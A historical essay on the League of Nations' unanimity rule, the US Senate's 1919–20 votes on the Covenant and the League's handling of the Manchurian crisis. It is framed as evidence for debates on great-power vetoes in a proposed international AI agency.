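# The United States' Absence from the League of Nations as an Argument for Great-Power Vetoes, and Its Bearing on an International AI Agency

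## The League of Nations, its voting rule and the argument drawn from its failure

The League of Nations was an intergovernmental organisation that the victors of the First World War founded to keep the peace. It began work in January 1920, was based in Geneva, and dissolved itself in April 1946, after the United Nations had replaced it. Woodrow Wilson, the US president, was its main proponent, but the US Senate refused its consent to the treaty that established the League, and the United States never joined. Sixty-three other states were members at some point. Japan, Germany and Italy withdrew during the 1930s, and the League failed to prevent a second world war.

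The League's history is often cited as evidence that a world body must give the strongest states a veto or do without them. The founders of the United Nations gave five states a veto in 1945. The argument now matters for proposals for an international AI agency, because developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable systems. Whether the history supports the argument depends a good deal on how the League made decisions, particularly what a member could and could not block by voting.

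### Organs and membership

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, formed Part I of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty with Germany. UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919) reproduces its preamble and 26 articles. The Covenant provided for an Assembly of all members, a smaller Council, and a permanent Secretariat of non-voting staff. Each member had one vote in the Assembly and, if it sat on the Council, one vote there. Both bodies could take up any matter affecting world peace, and neither stood above the other. A state not on the original list needed the approval of two thirds of the Assembly to join. Any member could leave after two years' notice.

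Great powers held permanent seats on the Council, and the Assembly elected other members for limited terms. The Covenant reserved the first permanent seats for the "Principal Allied and Associated Powers", which meant the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. Under Article 5, the US president was to summon the first meetings of the Council and the Assembly. Because the United States did not join, the Council started with four permanent members. Germany gained a permanent seat in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934.

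Some members opposed permanent seats altogether. The League of Nations (1938) set out their objections and the usual replies in a booklet for the Council's hundredth session. Some critics said that permanent seats violated the equality of states. Defenders replied that states are unequal in fact, and that the great powers would bear the heaviest burdens in a crisis, above all in applying sanctions. Other critics wanted to elect the entire Council. They argued that the great powers would normally win election anyway, and that the Assembly could pass over any of them that obstructed the League's work. Defenders answered that the great powers' presence was too important to leave to an election.

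Permanent and elected members of the League Council had equal votes. France had a permanent seat and Belgium had to win election to the Council, but either could block a decision while serving on it.

### The unanimity rule and its exceptions

This followed from Article 5, which required decisions of both organs to have "the agreement of all the Members of the League represented at the meeting" unless the Covenant or the peace treaty expressly provided otherwise. The word "veto" does not appear in the Covenant, but this rule gave one to every member represented at the meeting. A member that stayed away could not block a decision.

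The lawyer Robert James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, puts the number of vetoes at up to 15 in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. The Council figure changed as great powers joined and left and as smaller states gained more elected seats. The seat numbers below come from the League of Nations booklet, and the totals are their sums.

| From | Permanent members | Elected members | Possible vetoes |
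|---|---|---|---|
| The Covenant's plan, with the United States | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| January 1920 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| September 1922 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| September 1926 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| October 1933 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| September 1934 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| March 1935 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| October 1935 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| October 1936 | 4 | 11 | 15 |

So the Council formally had 16 seats for about six months, one more than James's maximum, because Germany and Japan had both given notice in 1933 but remained members on paper until 1935. The same two states explain his figure for the Assembly. The membership dates in the US State Department's annotated edition, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, yield 60 formal members in the winter of 1934–35, and 58 without Germany and Japan. Germany stopped attending as soon as it gave notice, and an absent state had no veto, so James's lower numbers are probably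 the better guide to how many states could block a decision. Article 4 also entitled any state whose interests were specially affected by an item to sit on the Council as a member for that item, and on a plain reading of Article 5, the Council then needed that state's agreement as well.

Small states did use this power. In September 1923 the Assembly voted on a resolution that Canada had sought, to interpret and soften one of the Covenant's main obligations. The principal powers voted for it and a number of states abstained. Persia cast the only vote against it, according to the international law article *The League of Nations and Unanimity* (1925), and that one vote defeated it.

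The unanimity rule had some meaningful exceptions. The Council and the Assembly decided procedural matters by a majority of the members present. The Covenant treated appointing a committee of investigation as procedural, so a state could not veto an inquiry into its own conduct merely by voting against the committee. Admitting a member required a two-thirds vote of the Assembly. Practice also loosened the rule a little. Under a ruling it accepted in 1921, the Assembly had to be unanimous to "take the view" that something was so, but it could "recommend" by a bare majority. *The League of Nations and Unanimity* calls this remarkable, which seems fair.

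The exception with the greatest political weight was in Article 15, which dealt with disputes serious enough to threaten war. If members did not take such a dispute to arbitration or to a court, they had to bring it to the Council. The Council first tried to settle it. If that failed, it published a report with recommendations, which it could adopt unanimously or by majority, and the legal effect depended on which:

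- If every Council member other than the parties to the dispute agreed to the report, all members of the League were bound not to go to war with any party that complied with it.
- If even one Council member outside the dispute disagreed, a majority could still publish its report, but no such duty followed. Members kept the right to take whatever action they thought necessary "for the maintenance of right and justice".

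The parties' votes did not count in this test. Either party could have the dispute moved to the Assembly by asking within fourteen days. An Assembly report had the same force if all the states on the Council and a majority of the other members agreed to it, excluding the parties. Japan was the only state to vote against the Assembly's 1933 report on Manchuria, and its vote did not count because it was a party to the dispute. Under Article 15, the Council could not make a recommendation if it found that a dispute arose from a matter solely within one party's domestic jurisdiction.

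Article 16 had a similar exception for expulsion. The Council could expel a member that had broken the Covenant if every other state represented on the Council agreed, even if the accused did not.

A great power on the Council could veto most decisions about disputes between other countries, but it had a much weaker veto over decisions about disputes in which it was involved.

### Obligations that needed no vote

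A veto allowed a state to block decisions that the League's organs took at meetings. The Covenant also contained standing obligations, which were duties written into the treaty itself that bound members without any further vote. A veto gave no protection against these obligations, because a state had already accepted them by ratifying the treaty before it sat in the Council.

Article 12 required members to submit a dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council before going to war. Under Article 16, a member that attacked another without doing so had automatically committed an act of war against every other member. The others undertook "immediately" to cut off trade and finance with it, to stop all dealings between its nationals and theirs, and to prevent dealings between its nationals and those of states outside the League. No League body had to meet first, so no delegate could block these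 measures with a vote. The Council voted only at the next stage, when it had the duty to recommend what military, naval or air forces each government should contribute.

Article 16 did not say who would decide whether such an attack had taken place. In 1921 the Assembly adopted amendments under which the Council would give an opinion on that question and could postpone the economic measures for particular members. This would have changed part of Article 16 from a standing obligation into a matter for a vote. The amendments never took effect, and the US State Department's annotated edition lists them as still awaiting ratification.

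Article 10 had the same two layers. Its first sentence set a standing obligation, under which members undertook to "respect and preserve" the territory and political independence of every other member against outside aggression. Its second sentence required a decision, since the Council was to "advise upon the means" of fulfilling that obligation. Persia's 1923 vote was about this article, and it shows an awkward effect of the unanimity rule, which helps to keep a standing obligation in force once it is in the treaty because any member can veto an attempt to interpret it away.

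Before the Senate decided on the treaty, its Foreign Relations Committee questioned Wilson at the White House on 19 August 1919. The transcript is the committee's *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919). Wilson's opening statement relied on the veto. He said the Council could give no advice under Article 10 without the American vote, unless the United States was itself a party to the matter, and that Congress remained free to reject the advice anyway. He called the undertaking in Article 10 "a moral, not a legal, obligation".

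The senators' questions concerned the first sentence of the article rather than the second. William Borah of Idaho asked whether an undisputed invasion would not immediately create a legal obligation. Wilson conceded a legal obligation to apply the Covenant's "automatic punishments", though not to go to war. Porter McCumber of North Dakota asked whether the country would not be as free to refuse a commercial boycott as to refuse to send troops. Wilson replied that it would be only in some cases, because a breach of certain articles brought on an automatic boycott, "and in that we would have no choice". Warren Harding of Ohio raised the opposite concern, asking what use the duties were if they were only moral and each country could decide that a given victim did not deserve its help.

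Wilson's distinction between moral and legal obligations differs from the one between standing obligations and voted decisions. To him, a legal obligation bound a state to do a particular thing under certain sanctions, while a moral obligation left the state to judge whether the duty applied to the case at hand. But such a moral obligation is still a standing one, because it exists whether or not the Council has met. Wilson called the duty to help repel an undisputed aggression "absolutely compelling".

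Later legal opinion also suggests that Wilson's claim about the American vote was less secure than he made it sound. By 1925 the Institute of International Law, a learned society of jurists, had concluded that the Council could give its advice under Article 10 by a majority. *The League of Nations and Unanimity* reports this and doubts, on the same reasoning, that recommendations of force under Article 16 had to be unanimous. Nobody at the White House meeting seems to have raised the point. Wilson and Gilbert Hitchcock, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, both assumed that unanimity was required.

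James asks why a state with a veto on the Council would have objected to the League, and points to obligations that looked "hard-wired" into the Covenant. He adds that Article 10 became virtually a dead letter because no country felt unconditionally compelled to fight for another's borders, but the senators of 1919 could not have known this and had to judge the commitment as written.

### The argument in four steps

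The case for great-power vetoes is usually made in separate remarks about the League and the United Nations. The combined argument is as follows.

1. **The League failed largely because the United States was absent.** The usual mechanism is economic. Frank Walters, a historian of the League whom James cites, asked what aggressor would fear its sanctions while the world's greatest markets remained open. James also lists the absence of an economic power like the United States among the defects from which the leaders of the Second World War drew lessons. The same list includes too many vetoes, the League's inability to command a military response, and Soviet resentment at expulsion.

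2. **The United States stayed out because it feared losing control of its commitments.** This is a claim about motive. Its best-known evidence is the warning by Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the foreign relations committee, that Article 10 would take away American sovereignty and usurp the power of Congress to declare war.

3. **A veto gives that control and so brings great powers in.** Richard Goldstone, a judge whom James quotes as an example of the common view, says there is "no question" that China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States would have stayed out of the United Nations without permanent membership and the veto. James's own thesis is that the number, the holders and the scope of the vetoes could all have come out differently.

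4. **A body with all the great powers and their vetoes achieves more than a body without them.** The first three steps at most explain how to get the great powers to join. To turn that into advice one also has to believe that their membership is worth what the veto costs, including all the decisions that the body will then fail to take.

Each step can fail separately. Someone might accept that a veto attracts great powers and still think that a smaller body without them would do more. The link between the second and third steps depends on what "control" means. A state may want control over the decisions a body takes after it joins, which a veto provides. Or it may want control over the duties it accepts by joining, which requires different treaty text or a reservation (a condition limiting what the treaty binds it to).

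## Why the Senate refused the Covenant, 1919 to 1920

Senators voted against the Covenant for opposing reasons. Some rejected the League on any terms, while others hoped to join it without conditions. Fear of losing control therefore does not fully explain why the United States stayed out.

### The groups in the Senate

Because the Covenant was part of the peace treaty with Germany, senators had to vote on the League and the peace together. Approval required two thirds of those voting, or 64 votes if all 96 senators took part. The historian Thomas Bailey's *Woodrow Wilson Wouldn’t Yield* counts 47 Democrats and 49 Republicans. Most Democrats followed Wilson and wanted the treaty as he had signed it. About a dozen Republicans were mild reservationists, who would join the League on modest conditions. About twenty, led by Lodge, were strong reservationists, who wanted stricter conditions. Another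 dozen or so, led by Borah and Hiram Johnson of California, were irreconcilables, who opposed membership altogether.

Bailey's numbers are rounded and don't assign a few Republicans to any group. The groups also followed party lines less closely than in his count, since *The Versailles Treaty Fight*, an essay in Ohio State University's history magazine *Origins*, places a fair number of Democrats among the mild reservationists.

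The Senate could attach a reservation by simple majority, but final approval of the treaty took two thirds. Bailey argues that Wilson could have won over the mild reservationists and, with their help, voted down Lodge's conditions and substituted gentler ones. That seems right about the reservations, but 47 Democrats and a dozen mild reservationists come to only about 59 votes. To pass, any version would also have had to satisfy at least five strong reservationists, who followed Lodge, and in practice more than five, because a few Democrats disliked the treaty too.

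### The votes of November 1919 and March 1920

On 19 November 1919 the Senate first voted on the treaty with fourteen reservations, rejecting it by 39 votes to 55. Wilson's Democrats and the irreconcilables made up the majority. The Senate then agreed, by 63 to 30, to reconsider, according to *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 130* in Voteview's database of congressional roll calls. After several hours of procedural argument, it again rejected the treaty with reservations, by 41 to 51, according to *Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*, a press report in Utah Digital Newspapers. Oscar Underwood, a Democrat from Alabama, then proposed ratification without conditions, which failed by 38 to 53, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 139*.

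The Senate took up the treaty again in early 1920 and voted on it, with a revised set of fifteen reservations, on 19 March. The result was 49 to 35 (Congressional Record, 1920).

| Date | Question | For | Against | Needed | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | Treaty with 14 reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 | 24 |
| 19 November 1919 | Motion to reconsider | 63 | 30 | Majority | Carried |
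| 19 November 1919 | Treaty with 14 reservations, second vote | 41 | 51 | 62 | 21 |
| 19 November 1919 | Treaty without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 | 23 |
| 19 March 1920 | Treaty with 15 reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 | 7 |

Later accounts often get these votes wrong. *The Senate and the League of Nations*, a summary on the U.S. Senate's website, omits the second vote on the treaty with reservations. Voteview's numbering leaves room for eight roll calls between the motion to reconsider and Underwood's resolution, and the missing vote was presumably one of them. Origins reverses the order of the November votes. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center dates the vote on the unreserved treaty a day late. It also gives the March 1920 result as 35 to 49, which turns the treaty's only majority, won with reservations attached, into a majority against it.

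Absences did not change the March result. Twelve senators did not vote, but the Congressional Record gives their positions because they had paired, an arrangement in which absent senators on opposite sides cancel each other out. Since the treaty needed a two-thirds majority, each absent opponent was paired with two absent supporters. Eight of the twelve favoured the resolution and four opposed it, so a full Senate would have divided 57 to 39. That is seven short of the 64 votes needed, the same shortfall as in the actual vote.

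Bailey counts 21 Democrats for the treaty in March and 23 against. The other 12 opponents were Republicans. If seven of those 23 Democrats had changed sides, the Senate would have approved American membership in the League.

### What the reservations would have changed

In March 1919, 39 senators and senators-elect announced that they would not accept the League in its first draft. Wilson took their main complaints back to Paris. The revised Covenant named the Monroe Doctrine, the long-standing US policy against European interference in the Americas, protected domestic matters, and allowed withdrawal. In August, Wilson told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the conference had accepted every American suggestion. The Senate's reservations covered all three subjects again, but by then senators were mostly asking who would decide what these clauses meant.

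The November text appears in Lodge (1919), in *The Senate and the League of Nations*. Five of its reservations bear most directly on control.

The Covenant allowed a member to leave after two years' notice if it had fulfilled its obligations. Under the Senate's reservation on withdrawal, the United States alone would judge whether it had done so. Wilson had told Borah in August that he read the clause the same way. The reservation also allowed Congress to give notice by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. The Senate adopted the reservation 50 to 35, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 75*. Thomas Gore, a Democrat from Oklahoma, had tried to let the president give notice as well, but Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 71* shows that his amendment lost 18 to 68.

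Under the Senate's reservation to Article 10, the United States would assume "no obligation to preserve the territorial integrity or political independence" of any other country unless Congress so decided in a particular case. The reservation also barred the use of American forces under any article of the treaty without a decision of Congress. In March 1920 the Senate widened it to cover the country's resources and "any form of economic discrimination" as well as its forces.

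Under Article 15 the Council would decide whether a dispute fell within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Lodge's text reserved that decision to the United States and listed examples, including immigration, labour and the tariff.

The United States alone would interpret the Monroe Doctrine, and no dispute that it considered related to the doctrine could go to arbitration or to a League inquiry.

The British Empire had six votes in the Assembly, one each for Britain, four self-governing dominions and India, while the United States would have had one. In November 1919 the Senate refused to be bound by any League decision in which a member and its dominions had together cast more than one vote. In March 1920 it added a demand that the Covenant be amended to give the United States as many votes as any such group. It also kept its refusal to be bound by findings in a dispute between the United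 States and any part of an empire if any part of that empire had voted on the dispute.

The reservations on domestic questions and the Monroe Doctrine covered matters on which a Council vote would have protected the United States least. Under Article 15, the votes of the parties to a dispute did not count, so the United States could not have vetoed a report on its own quarrel with Mexico or Japan. Wilson acknowledged this gap in his opening statement to the committee but treated it as minor, saying that if the United States was a party, "the trouble is hers anyhow".

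The complaint that the British Empire would have six votes to the United States' one had some substance, though probably less than the ratio suggests. Under a unanimity rule, six votes can block no more than one can. But the extra votes do count in elections and wherever a majority decides, as it partly did in disputes moved to the Assembly.

Most of the other reservations moved power from the League, or from the president, to Congress. No American could represent the country at the League without legislation. No money could go to the League without an appropriation, although the March version made an exception for a share of some secretariat costs. A League plan to limit armaments would not bind the United States until Congress accepted it. Joseph Robinson, a Democrat from Arkansas, complained in November that the withdrawal clause excluded the president from a decision in which the Constitution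 gave him a part. He was right, and his complaint shows that the struggle over "control" was partly between Congress and the president.

The reservations left some standing obligations in place. Lodge's eleventh reservation only softened the Article 16 duty to cut off trade. It let Americans keep dealing with an offending state's nationals living in the United States or a third country, but gave no such permission for trade with that state's own territory. On a plain reading, most of what Wilson called the "automatic boycott" would have survived.

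### The demand that other powers accept the terms

Lodge's resolution made American ratification depend on other governments accepting the reservations, a condition that changed between the two sets of votes. The November version required at least three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan to accept them in an exchange of notes. Robinson thought the clause's only possible purpose was to make ratification difficult. He pointed in particular to a reservation on Shantung, a Chinese province where the treaty gave Japan Germany's former rights. He said Japan would certainly refuse it, and Britain and France probably would too.

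On 19 March Lodge replaced the clause with one that required all the allied and associated powers to accept the reservations, not only three of the four largest. But a government that made no objection before the United States deposited its ratification would count as having accepted them. Lodge told the Senate that he had never been satisfied with the November wording and that silent assent was the normal diplomatic practice. He cited reservations that American delegates had made at The Hague, which other governments had accepted without comment. By then the Senate had also revised the Shantung reservation so that it no longer named China and Japan.

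The new clause made acceptance easier in form, because no government had to sign the Senate's language. It also let any of the other signatories, about thirty states by Lodge's count, keep the United States out by objecting. Lodge said the country would then stay out until the objector gave way. George Norris of Nebraska, an irreconcilable, warned that a president could deposit the ratification before other governments had time to object, and nobody would then know whether the United States was in the League. Lodge replied that any president would allow a reasonable time.

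### Why the veto did not satisfy senators

Wilson had relied on the American veto in his August statement, and Hitchcock returned to it when the committee's questions became difficult. Harding described a case in which Balkan states attacked territory under Italian control and the Council called on members for troops, and he asked whether the United States would break its word if it stayed out. Wilson said the country would judge for itself whether it was obliged to act. Hitchcock added that the Council could act only unanimously, so the American delegate would already have agreed to its advice. Wilson replied, "We would always in such case advise ourselves."

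This answer raised a new objection. John Sharp Williams, a Mississippi Democrat who supported the treaty, asked whether the United States would be untrue to its word if it agreed that the case had arisen and then did nothing. Wilson said it certainly would. Borah concluded that the power to decide had passed from Congress to one man on the Council. Williams denied this but added that Congress would be acting dishonourably if it refused to follow the Council, which supported Borah's point. Congress kept the legal right to refuse, as Wilson and Key Pittman of Nevada insisted, but an American vote in favour would have made refusal look like bad faith.

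The veto therefore protected the United States only when its delegate voted no, because a yes vote would put pressure on Congress, which had the constitutional power to declare war. Wilson said it was inconceivable that a delegate would vote for advice leading to war without public support. But this was an assurance about how presidents and their delegates would behave, and a senator who distrusted Wilson had little reason to accept it.

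The "moral" obligation of Article 10 caused a related difficulty. Wilson had already called the duty compelling where the aggression was beyond dispute. When Harding pressed him, he added that a moral obligation was superior to a legal one and had greater binding force. Wilson was trying to reassure both other countries and the Senate. He called Article 10 the backbone of the Covenant, so other countries had to be able to rely on it, but he also told senators that Congress could interpret it freely. If he meant the first claim seriously, the second gave senators less comfort. Because this was a standing obligation, no American vote on the Council could cancel it.

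McCumber, a mild reservationist, said that many senators and much of the public believed the country would have to obey the Council's advice. He suggested a reservation making clear that Congress could use its own judgment and that declining the advice would not breach the treaty. Wilson answered that they differed "only as to the form of action". He was willing to issue an interpretation alongside the ratification, but not to put one in the resolution itself, because other governments would then have to agree to it and might follow with conditions of their own. By August, the president and at least one moderate Republican agreed on what the duty meant but disagreed about whether to make that meaning binding on others.

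Borah made the most direct attack on the veto in his speech of 19 November, which is printed with Lodge's reservations. "However you view the question of unanimous consent, it does not protect us," he told the Senate. He repeated the complaint that one delegate would speak for 110 million people, but he also argued from how states bargain. Prussia, Austria and Russia had partitioned Poland unanimously. The powers at Paris had unanimously given Shantung to Japan, although Wilson disliked the decision, because Japan threatened not to sign. Borah expected that a great power on the Council would likewise threaten to leave the League unless it got its way, and that the American delegate would give in to save the organisation.

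This is a good argument against trusting a veto too far. A state that values an organisation more than the other members do will find it hard to block them, even when the rules allow it. The Shantung example is credible, since Bailey also describes Wilson as yielding reluctantly to a Japanese threat to leave the conference. But the example does not show that a veto is useless, because a government that cared less about the League than Wilson did could have held out. In any case, Borah would have opposed membership on any terms. He said that no reservation had met his objections, and that membership itself would end the policy of avoiding entangling alliances.

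The Senate voted directly on whether to take control of the veto away from the American delegate. On 18 November Wesley Jones, a Republican from Washington, proposed that the American member of the Council should not consent to anything that might involve US forces until Congress had authorised it. The Senate rejected this by 34 to 50 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 115*). The result makes it harder to argue that the delegate's power was most senators' main concern. However, the reservation on Article 10 already left the use of force to Congress, and some of the 50 may have thought that was enough.

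### Party, illness and principle

Historians have offered explanations for the defeat that have little to do with the Covenant's text, including partisanship. Wilson had asked voters for a Democratic Congress in October 1918, but Republicans won both chambers. He took no senators to Paris and only one Republican, a minor figure. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*, Lodge said he had never expected to hate anyone in politics as he hated Wilson. Lodge spent two weeks of the committee's time reading the treaty aloud, though it was already in print. Bailey adds that Republicans had little to gain from ratifying a Democratic president's treaty.

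Partisanship explains the delay and the bitterness better than it explains the final result. Lodge and 27 other Republicans voted for the treaty with reservations in March. After the November defeat, he had negotiated with Democrats over compromise wording and, in Bailey's account, was making progress until Borah and other irreconcilables found out and threatened to remove him as leader. The Council on Foreign Relations leaves open whether Lodge offered his reservations in good faith or to destroy the treaty. His conduct that winter is some evidence of good faith, or at least of a willingness to see the treaty pass on his own terms.

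Another explanation centres on Wilson. He collapsed during a speaking tour in late September 1919 and soon afterwards had a stroke that paralysed his left side. His wife and doctor restricted visitors and kept bad news from him. When Hitchcock suggested a concession shortly before the November vote, Wilson replied, "Let Lodge compromise!" On 18 November he wrote to Hitchcock that Lodge's resolution amounted to the "nullification of the treaty" and asked the treaty's supporters to vote against the resolution. Illness probably hardened him, but it cannot be the whole cause. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes him as saying in July, before the major stroke, that the Senate would have to "take its medicine", and in August he made a reasoned argument against binding reservations.

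The evidence of Wilson's influence on the Democrats is strong. Robert Owen, an Oklahoma Democrat who voted for the treaty, told the Senate in March that every Democrat would support the resolution if they did not believe the president wanted it defeated. That was an exaggeration, since James Reed of Missouri, for one, had long attacked the treaty as too favourable to Britain. But the treaty needed only seven of the 23 Democrats who voted no, so Wilson's instructions would have decided the outcome if Owen was right about roughly a third of them.

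Some senators also objected on principle, which is usually what people mean when they say that the United States feared for its sovereignty. The irreconcilables certainly did. Origins warns against calling them isolationists, since Borah and Johnson were anti-imperialists who saw the treaty as a violation of international law. Borah did object in his speech that the League would make the United States a party to ruling subject peoples by force, though he devoted more of the speech to the danger of entangling alliances. Lodge's objection was narrower. He had supported the idea of a league before the war's end but feared that Article 10 would put American soldiers at other countries' disposal. Such concerns are enough to explain why the strong reservationists rejected the treaty as Wilson brought it home, but not why the treaty was defeated in March 1920, since the reservations had addressed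 those concerns by then.

These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different senators. The irreconcilables objected on principle, the reservationists objected to particular duties, and most of the Democrats who voted no did so out of loyalty to Wilson. Partisanship made it harder for the last two groups to agree. The claim that the United States stayed out to keep control is true of many senators who voted against the unreserved treaty in November. It fits poorly with the 23 Democrats whose votes defeated the reserved treaty in March, since most of them had been willing to accept the Covenant without extra safeguards.

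### Whether membership with reservations was possible

The outcome in the Senate was close. Bailey estimates that about four fifths of senators said they favoured the treaty in some form. He and the Council on Foreign Relations both think the Senate would probably have approved it if Wilson had compromised, and the March figures support them.

The president was the larger obstacle. Even after the Senate consented, Wilson would have had to deposit the ratification, and Bailey thinks he would almost certainly have shelved a treaty that carried Lodge's reservations. Hitchcock, Wilson's leader in the Senate, seems to have expected the same. He asked on 19 March what would happen "in the improbable condition" of the treaty reaching the president and the equally improbable one of his accepting it. Irvine Lenroot, a Wisconsin Republican who voted for the resolution, said after the defeat that the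 treaty might as well go back to the White House until Wilson was willing to let his followers ratify it. Bailey gives the two-thirds rule little blame because seven more votes would only have sent the treaty to Wilson, who would probably have refused to ratify it.

The other signatories are harder to judge. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Britain and France indicated they would accept the reservations. Bailey says only that the Allies would probably have found some way to accept, because they badly needed American economic support. Robinson had expected Japan to refuse, but he was speaking about the earlier wording on Shantung. Under the March clause, a single objection from a much smaller state would also have held up American entry. Wilson never put the terms to other governments, so nobody can be confident that none would have objected. Most would probably still have preferred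 that the United States join with conditions rather than stay out.

Wilson hoped the 1920 presidential election would serve as a referendum on the League. Harding won by about seven million votes after taking several positions on the League, and in 1921 the Senate approved a separate treaty with Germany that left out the Covenant.

The vote on Underwood's resolution comes closest to testing the veto by itself. The resolution would have accepted the Covenant as written, with a permanent seat and the power to block most Council decisions, and it fell 23 votes short. Four months later, the treaty with the same veto and fifteen reservations fell seven short. The comparison is imperfect, because public pressure for a settlement had grown in the meantime. But the reservations won much of the support that the argument for great-power vetoes expects the veto to win. None of them provided for a stronger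 vote on the Council. Only one provided for more votes of any kind, and its aim was equality with the British Empire.

The veto may well have been necessary for American entry, but it was far from sufficient. Wilson and Hitchcock relied on the unanimity rule because it was one of the best reassurances they had. The Senate never voted on a Covenant that let a majority of the Council direct the United States, and such a Covenant would surely have done worse. But senators also wanted the treaty's duties to wait for a decision of Congress, and entry required a president willing to ratify on those terms.

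## The League without the United States, 1920 to 1939

The Senate's decision left the League without the world's largest economy. The British historian Fisher, in *A History of Europe* (1938), called this the "gravest blow of all" because the League could not enforce economic sanctions without American agreement. Walters later made the same point, that sanctions could not be enforced while American markets stayed open.

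The American absence competes with other explanations for the League's failure. The unanimity rule may have kept the League from acting. Britain and France, its strongest remaining members, may have been unwilling to act under any rules. Other great powers were also outside the League for part of the period. The Soviet Union joined only in 1934, Germany was a working member only from 1926 to 1933, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1933 and Italy in 1937. The crises over Manchuria and Ethiopia, which did the most to ruin the League's reputation, allow a rough test of each explanation.

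### Disputes the League settled

The League settled some disputes without American membership. Sweden and Finland both claimed the Åland Islands, whose people mostly spoke Swedish. In 1921 the Council left the islands with Finland but required guarantees for the islanders' language and self-government. Sweden disliked the result but accepted it. In 1933 Colombia appealed to the League after Peruvians seized Leticia, a town on the Amazon. A League commission ran the town for a year and then returned it to Colombia. The United States cooperated with the League's committee on that dispute as a non-member.

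The threat of sanctions also worked at least twice before 1935, according to an essay on the history website Bunk. The first time was in 1921, when the League stopped a Yugoslav incursion into northern Albania. American markets were open to Yugoslavia too, but they were presumably a poor substitute for trade with its neighbours.

None of these cases set the League against a great power. James quotes a remark attributed to the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini that the League did very well when sparrows shouted but was no good when eagles fell out. Still, the early successes rule out the simplest version of the argument, that sanctions were useless from the day the Senate voted.

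### Manchuria and the votes Japan could block

In September 1931 Japanese troops guarding a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, began to occupy the surrounding territory. China appealed to the League Council under Article 11, which allowed any member to bring a threat to peace before it. The US State Department's *List of Papers* summarises a telegram of 20 September in which the American consul in Geneva reported that the Chinese delegate preferred to act under one of two other treaties, because Japan had the stronger position in the League. The United States belonged to both treaties, one of which was the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, whose parties had renounced war.

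Japan's vote blocked only one of the League's main decisions in the sixteen months from its veto to its walkout. Many accounts say simply that Japan vetoed League action. James, for example, writes that it vetoed a condemnatory resolution and left the League.

| Date | Body | Decision | Japan's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1931 | Council, Article 11 | Japan to withdraw as the safety of its nationals allowed | Agreed | Adopted |
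| 15 October 1931 | Council, procedure | Invite the United States to take part | Alone against | Adopted by majority |
| 24 October 1931 | Council, Article 11 | Japan to withdraw by 16 November | Alone against | Blocked, 13 to 1 |
| 10 December 1931 | Council, Article 11 | Send a commission of inquiry | Agreed | Adopted |
| 24 February 1933 | Assembly, Article 15 | Adopt a report on the dispute | Alone against | Adopted, 42 to 1 |

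The Council treated the invitation to the United States as a procedural matter, so a majority was enough. *League Action*, a press report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, records that the Japanese delegate, Yoshizawa, cast the only vote against the invitation.

Nine days later Japan did have a veto, because Article 11 did not exclude the votes of the parties. The resolution of 24 October was milder than "condemnatory" suggests. Its text, in the journal of the League of Nations (1931), recalls promises that both governments had already made. It calls on Japan to withdraw its troops into the railway zone before the Council's next meeting, and on China to protect Japanese residents in the territory the troops left. Ireland's delegate, Seán Lester, wrote in *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)* (1931) that Japan's own draft had received one vote. As far as he could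 discover, the Council had never before taken a public roll-call vote on a draft resolution. Because Japan opposed it, the resolution did not bind the parties. *No Agreement*, a press report in Papers Past, called it "merely a record of opinion".

The veto mainly deprived the League of a deadline. As Lester noted, the resolution of 30 September still stood. But it let Japan delay its withdrawal for as long as it could say that its nationals were unsafe. The October text would have required Japan to withdraw by a set date, but it did not commit other members to act if Japan ignored that date. Lester was fairly hopeful even so. He thought Japan had suffered "a heavy moral defeat" and that making a first-class power answer to the Council was already a substantial success, but Japan did not withdraw.

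In December 1931 the Council, with Japan's consent, agreed to send a commission led by the British peer Lord Lytton. According to *The League of Nations starts its conciliation machinery*, its task was to supply information rather than to work out a settlement. On 29 January 1932 China invoked Article 15. The Assembly's resolution of that March, in a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, takes up this request and notes that both parties had agreed to all the Council's earlier resolutions. Under Article 15 the Assembly could adopt a report without Japan's agreement, and in February 1933 it adopted one that drew on Lytton's findings, recommended a Japanese withdrawal and upheld Chinese sovereignty. The report also recommended, according to ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*, that states should not recognise Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in Manchuria. Japan's delegation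 walked out, and the Japanese army went on to occupy the neighbouring province of Jehol.

Article 16 obliged members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. Sanctions therefore did not depend on any of these votes, and Japan could not use its vote to stop other members from imposing them. But members first had to judge that Japan had committed such a breach, and the great powers avoided that conclusion.

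When Japan attacked China again in 1937, it had already left the League and had no vote to cast. The Assembly found Japan's operations contrary to its treaty obligations, and Japan declined an invitation to accept a member's duties for the dispute (League of Nations, 1938). The League's members still organised no joint sanctions. If the unanimity rule had been the main obstacle in 1931, Japan's departure should have made more difference than it did.

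### American cooperation in 1931

The United States took part in the Manchurian dispute more actively than the word "absence" implies. In a message to the League's secretary-general dated 5 October 1931, Secretary of State Henry Stimson urged the League to assert "all the pressure and authority in its competence" and promised that the United States, acting independently, would try to reinforce what the League did. The text is in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Consul at Geneva (Gilbert)* (1931). The department also printed a later statement by China's delegation that quoted the message's main points.

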